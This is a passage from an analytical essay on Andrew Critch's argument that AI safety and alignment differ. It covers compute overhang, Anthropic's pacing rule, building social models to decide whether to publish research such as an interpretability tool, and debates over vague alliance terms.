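Critch's remaining reason for separating the two scales is the compute overhang. Suppose the computing power available for AI doubles every year, and AGI requires only one more idea. If the idea comes now, developers can scale it up only as fast as new chips arrive. If it comes in five years, they can immediately use 32 times as much computing power. AI might then go from modest to overwhelming before anyone had learned to handle the early versions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar argument in *Planning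 for AGI and beyond* (2023), saying that many at the company thought short timelines with a slow takeoff were the safest combination.

For this to work, chips have to accumulate at much the same rate whether or not AI advances, developers have to be able to use the stockpile quickly, and the smoother path has to be worth more than the lost years. The assumption about chips is the weakest, because successful AI attracts money for more of them. If faster progress meant that computing power tripled each year instead of doubling, it would grow 243-fold in five years instead of 32-fold. Critch himself was unhappy about what he called Altman's rush to build a $7 trillion computing cluster.

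The value of the lost years depends on how hard alignment is. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Someone who agrees will accept a lot of overhang to gain those years.

A slowdown can create its own overhang, though. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies move computing power away from capabilities research. In their example, capabilities research falls from 66% of computing power to 20%, and serving customers takes 51%. Companies would still have the chips, so one that abandoned the limit could more than triple its computing power for capabilities research almost overnight. Rules on chip production, or on how quickly companies may move chips back, would reduce this danger.

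Critch uses the overhang only to show that AI arriving sooner isn't necessarily more dangerous. One plausible situation in which delay does harm is enough for this, so he doesn't have to show that the world is in that situation now.

### Choosing work, and separating it by rule

Critch doesn't conclude that researchers should stop working on alignment, and one commenter warned against reading him that way. If AGI arrived without good alignment plans, the commenter argued, researchers would find little comfort in not having sped it up. The commenter wanted research that helps alignment more than capabilities, but admitted that such research is very hard to identify, so optimists will tend to do too much and cautious people too little. The commenter proposed putting more effort into strategy, to work out which projects are worth doing before starting them.

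The hostile commenter from the debate over the first myth said they had never met anyone in alignment circles who believed the second one either. That may be true of what people say when asked, but the career advice to prefer a "safety role" makes the same mistake. The LessWrong critic of that advice granted that weighing all the effects of a job is harder and often unpleasant, but replied that choosing a job by its label only solves an easier problem. For example, someone on a safety team might spend the year making a product more reliable so that it can ship sooner.

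In November 2026 Anthropic began an experiment with a rule that separates the two kinds of research. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by its chief executive (Amodei, 2026), calls for laws that include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors. As a small first step, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the offer hopelessly small. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach a critical level of capability, which would make the total wait only 84 days. The actual delay may be even shorter, because the rule lets capabilities researchers keep working with older models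 during each wait.

The rule also sorts research by its aim. Anthropic's safety researchers may use a new model from the first day, which gives them a small head start. If they used those two weeks to find a better way to make Claude follow instructions, they would be keeping to the rule, but the company could still use the method to make its next model a better research assistant. Amodei accepts a similar tension in Anthropic's strategy of leading the industry so that others copy its safety practices. He writes that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

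## The social model: what it contains and whether researchers can build one

Critch would have liked to offer "one weird trick" for telling which areas of AI are safe to advance, but says he doesn't know one. Instead, he tells researchers to build a social model of how their work will be used. He doesn't explain how to build one or how to tell when it is good enough to act on.

### What a social model has to state

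Critch doesn't list the parts, but a model that could change a decision would need to state at least five things:

- who will be able to use the research, including people the researcher never meant to help
- what each of them wants, and what their employer or market rewards
- whom they compete with, and how the research changes that competition
- which laws, contracts and customs restrain them, and who enforces these
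- what observation would show that the model is wrong

The last item is easy to leave out. A researcher who is sure that a company cares about safety can read a late release as caution and an early one as justified confidence, so nothing the company does will count against the belief.

A close precedent in engineering is the end-to-end hazard analysis that *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* calls for, which includes the context of use, the people affected, and the formal and informal institutions around the system. The people affected include some who never use the technology, such as pedestrians near a self-driving car. But a researcher who publishes a paper has to guess who will use it, whereas an engineer who analyses a railway signal usually knows which railway will install it.

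### Whether to publish an interpretability tool

Suppose a researcher has built a tool that shows which parts of a language model's internal activity produce a given answer. The researcher can put it online, share it with one company, or keep it private.

If the tool goes online, it will be available to every AI developer, to outside auditors, and to people who want to strip the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. If only one company gets it, its engineers can look for faults before release, but nobody outside can see what else they do with it. Keeping the tool private limits who can use it only until somebody else builds the same thing.

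To see the effect on competition, suppose the leading company is six months ahead of its nearest rival and the tool saves two months of work for any company that has it.

| Choice | Leader's lead | When the leader finishes its next system |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it private | 6 months | No change |
| Put it online | 6 months | 2 months sooner |
| Share it with the leader | 8 months | 2 months sooner |
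| Share it with the rival | 4 months | No change |

A longer lead is useful if the leader spends it on testing. Let $f$ be the fraction of its lead that the leader spends on testing before releasing the system. The leader tests for $6f$ months without the tool and $8f$ months with exclusive use of it. Sharing the tool with only the leader therefore adds $2f$ months of testing and brings the release forward by $2(1-f)$ months. If $f$ is 1, the world gets two more months of testing and the same release date, while if $f$ is 0, the system comes out two months sooner with no extra testing.

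This leaves out the tool's direct benefit. Each month of testing may find more faults, and that could easily matter more than the dates. The researcher can't learn $f$ by studying the tool, because $f$ depends on the company. The company's record is a better guide. If it cut its testing short the last time a rival released something, $f$ is probably low. The researcher may also be able to raise $f$ by making a minimum testing period a condition of sharing.

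Whatever the value of $f$, publishing leaves the lead at six months and brings the release forward by two months. The main benefit is outside scrutiny, which depends largely on whether auditors can get access to the leading company's models. Without that access, they can use the tool only on models that anyone can download, where people trying to remove safeguards can use it too. A researcher who is unsure whether to publish has some reason to start with a narrow release, because publishing can't be undone.

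### Where the safeguards should go

Critch is one of several writers who look for safety outside the AI system. In 2024 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI safety is not a property of a model. For example, a persuasive email written by a model can be harmless if it goes to a customer and harmful if it goes to the target of a fraud, and the model may have no information about who will receive it.

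*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply from the same year, accepts a number of their points but not the general rule. It argues that some safeguards make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it, and that deciding which takes care. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* describes the wider debate. Some supporters of controls on models think developers can prevent certain harmful outputs most efficiently while building the model. Critics say such controls prevent little harm and hinder useful products, research and competition. The Institute finds many of Narayanan and Kapoor's criticisms compelling but doesn't try to settle the debate.

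That dispute is about where to put a safeguard, whereas Critch is concerned with what people do with a safeguard once it exists. Someone can take a side in that dispute and still share Critch's worry.

Other scholars think "safety" already covers too much. AI systems can spread quickly and adapt to each user in ways that reinforce biases or worsen emotional problems, so people have come to count more and more kinds of harm as safety problems. An engineer can test whether a car's brakes fail in the rain, but has no comparable test for whether AI will weaken democracy. A profession that promises to handle both may end up with standards that mean very little. This is a serious objection to defining safety broadly enough to include a whole society. It is a weaker objection to Critch's advice, because he asks technical researchers to consider such harms when they choose their work, not to engineer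 them away.

### Alliances that depend on a vague word

Critch ends his post by warning that people who want a large alliance have a reason to blur the meanings of words. He had described the pattern a year earlier in *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term* (2023). Between 2008 and 2018 he informally interviewed dozens of people, mostly academics, about what they meant by "consciousness". He remembered about thirty of the conversations and sorted the answers into 17 kinds, including introspection, being awake, and a sense of purpose. When he told people about the other answers, more than 80% seemed surprised. Nearly all of them valued what they had described.

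Critch argues that people agree that conscious beings matter because each person has a different valued experience in mind. The more meanings "conscious" has, the more people can join the alliance. Pinning down the meaning would split it into smaller groups, so the alliances that last tend to be the ones that resist clarification. Critch says this resistance may be deliberate or just a habit.

Critch was reporting from memory, with few notes, and commenters also questioned his method. He had asked people to describe consciousness as a process with moving parts, and to avoid near-synonyms such as "awareness". One commenter pointed out that people asked to describe the moving parts of a refrigerator would also give different answers, though they all mean the same appliance. Critch replied that the answers about consciousness could have converged and didn't. That doesn't resolve the objection,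 because people can disagree about how a thing works while agreeing on what it is.

In 2023 Critch listed "alignment" and "safety" among other words that might work this way, but said he didn't want to argue those cases there. In 2024 he told readers to expect large alliances to conflate "technical safety", "alignment", "security" and "existential safety". For example, someone worried about rude chatbots and someone worried about extinction could both sign a petition for more AI safety funding, and the money could then go to work that only one of them wanted.

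One critic of technical fixes suggests that leading AI companies might gain from treating alignment and safety as the same thing. The companies admit that AI could be catastrophic but mostly describe the problem as one of technical alignment, and solving that problem could make them enormously rich and powerful. This motive isn't evidence that they equate alignment with safety on purpose, or that an alliance would break up if they stopped.

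Other explanations are less suspicious. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* treats AI safety as a "boundary object", a loose shared idea that lets different communities work together without agreeing on a definition. For example, a model could count as safe under SB 1047, a California bill, and still fall short of the White House's principles for safe and effective AI. A LessWrong commenter suggested, more simply, that people who work on any kind of safety naturally call it safety.

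A better version of Critch's interviews could help separate these accounts. An interviewer could ask people across the field what they mean by AI safety, show them each other's answers, and see whether they still want to support the same projects. If Critch is right, many will be surprised and some will withdraw their support. If the term is a boundary object, most will carry on. So far the evidence is thin. One commenter on the 2024 post complained that junior people use "AI safety" and "AI alignment" interchangeably, which suggests confusion. But LessWrong readers also gave hundreds of points to a post that attacks this confusion, which one wouldn't expect from a community that resists clarification. Those points are weak evidence, though, because it is easy to applaud clarity in general.

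### Critch's own social model

In October 2024, four months after the post, Critch explained his career in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*. He wrote that the response to the earlier post had encouraged him to share this explanation. His company collects patients' medical records, uses AI to help research their health questions, and prepares the patients for doctors' appointments.

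The link to extinction is economic. Critch gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before the end of 2029. If humanity keeps control of the first systems, he expects the greatest danger to come afterwards, mostly in the 2030s, as companies automate enough industries to run an economy that doesn't need people. He calls this "industrial dehumanization". He expects between 1 and 10% of people to accept it willingly, because they are comfortable with machines replacing humanity. From talking to hundreds of colleagues, he thinks more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, already feel this way. Obedient AI doesn't solve the problem, because it will obey these people too.

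Critch wants to strengthen industries that serve people and have no use for machines as customers, such as healthcare, farming, education and entertainment. Businesses in these industries need living customers, so they have a commercial reason to lobby for rules that keep people alive and well. Critch describes the aim as a kind of regulatory capture, with humanity as the special interest group. He still spends at least a day a week on controlling AI, but he thinks more people now work on that problem and few are preparing for what comes next.

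This model covers four of the five parts: the people involved, their motives, the rival machine economy and the rules that Critch hopes for. It is weaker on the fifth, what would prove it wrong. Readers can check his dates, but he offers no test of the crucial step from a successful health company to a human-centred economy. One reader asked how people could keep the rules in their favour without economic, political or military power. Critch replied that they must keep some of that power, and that they still have it in healthcare, among other places, as customers. But automation threatens customers' income, and patients without wages would depend on someone else to pay for treatment.

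Other readers found the plan too abstract, and one who came back to it later still didn't believe it. Another reader proposed a different plan based on a different social model. This reader argued that most people with power would strongly oppose extinction, so the obstacle is a lack of agreement that extinction is coming and about which policies would prevent it. On that view, AI tools that help people reason and reach agreement might do more good than a health company.

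### When social models conflict

In March 2026, Critch applied the same kind of thinking to people who campaign about AI risk. *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* argues that promoting enmity leads to conflict, and that conflict leads to catastrophe. Critch believes that some campaigning increases the risk of extinction, though he argues only for this causal chain. He allows that conflict can be constructive when both parties want a solution, but says that enemies generally don't look for one.

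In a LessWrong exchange about enmity towards AI companies, one commenter defended that enmity with their own social model. The commenter argued that a company racing to build AGI will use all its internal research, including what it calls safety research, to make its systems more capable. In the commenter's view, anyone who had thought of such companies as enemies could have predicted two years before ChatGPT that Christiano's work would advance capabilities. The commenter considered it damning that people on the forum had instead recommended jobs on OpenAI's safety teams.

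Amodei considers the same companies and competition but expects others to copy Anthropic's safety practices. A safety researcher with an offer from Anthropic would have good reason to accept it if Amodei is right, and to refuse it if the commenter is. Critch's chain doesn't settle the choice, because a researcher can turn down a job without making an enemy of the employer.

Each side can cite training from human feedback, which made models both more obedient and easier to sell. The researcher needs to know how much of a safety team's work makes products more capable, how often rivals copy a safety practice, and whether both would have happened anyway. Outsiders can see some of the copying but rarely what goes on inside a company. Employees can see more, but their salaries and friendships make one answer more comfortable. The two sides can use a careful social model to find out which facts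 they disagree about, but they have to get those facts from somewhere else.

### Whether anyone can do this well

One commenter doubted that good social models exist for any technology, even in hindsight. People made cars safer over a long time by inventing seatbelts and airbags, selling them and eventually requiring them by law. With asbestos and chlorofluorocarbons, which damaged the ozone layer, people also noticed the harm and then worked to reduce it. These cases suggest that a society can do quite well without much foresight if it can see the damage and has time to react. Extinction would leave nobody to react, so Critch needs foresight in a situation where there is no experience to learn from.

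Building a social model is easier if it only has to help with one decision. The researcher with the interpretability tool needs to know a few things about one company and its auditors, not how AI will change society, and can learn some of them from past behaviour. Past behaviour is a much less reliable guide for Critch's healthcare plan, which depends on how whole industries behave after an event that has never happened.

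AI researchers may also be badly prepared for this kind of work. A commenter with experience of studying social bias in AI complained that researchers in the field like to reduce complicated problems to a single number. They build safety tests from a few thousand examples, sometimes written by random online workers or by language models, and seldom ask how well these represent real dangers. Another commenter, trained in climate science, pointed out that many disciplines have deeply studied how research affects society, and that climate research already involves more of them, along with people outside universities. Technical researchers could ask such people for help instead of starting from nothing.

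One commenter applied Critch's own argument to social models, saying that a better one is also a technology and can be used for good or ill. For instance, a reformer could use an accurate account of which officials are able to stop a coup to decide whom to protect, and a plotter could use it to decide whom to replace first. This doesn't contradict Critch, who never says that social models are safe in themselves, but it does mean that someone who writes a detailed one has to decide whether to publish it.

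The advice also gives researchers little guidance on what to do. It rules out choosing a project by its label alone but allows almost any other choice, and a clever person can build a social model that justifies the job they already wanted. It doesn't ensure that people will think of the most important dangers, either. None of Critch's own examples involves a leader using obedient AI to seize power, a danger that far too few people are working on, according to *Extreme power concentration*. A researcher who had to list everyone able to use a new control technique, including generals and heads of government, would be less likely to miss this danger.

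The commenter who compared safety research to self-driving cars thought that institutions could take over some of the work. A carmaker releases research only in forms that make it money, and a safety institution could vet research and release it only while it remained beneficial. Such an institution could employ people who understand politics and business, and over many releases it could compare its predictions with what happened, which a single researcher can't do. But it would decide who gets powerful techniques first, so researchers would need to ask who funds it and who can overrule it before giving it their work.
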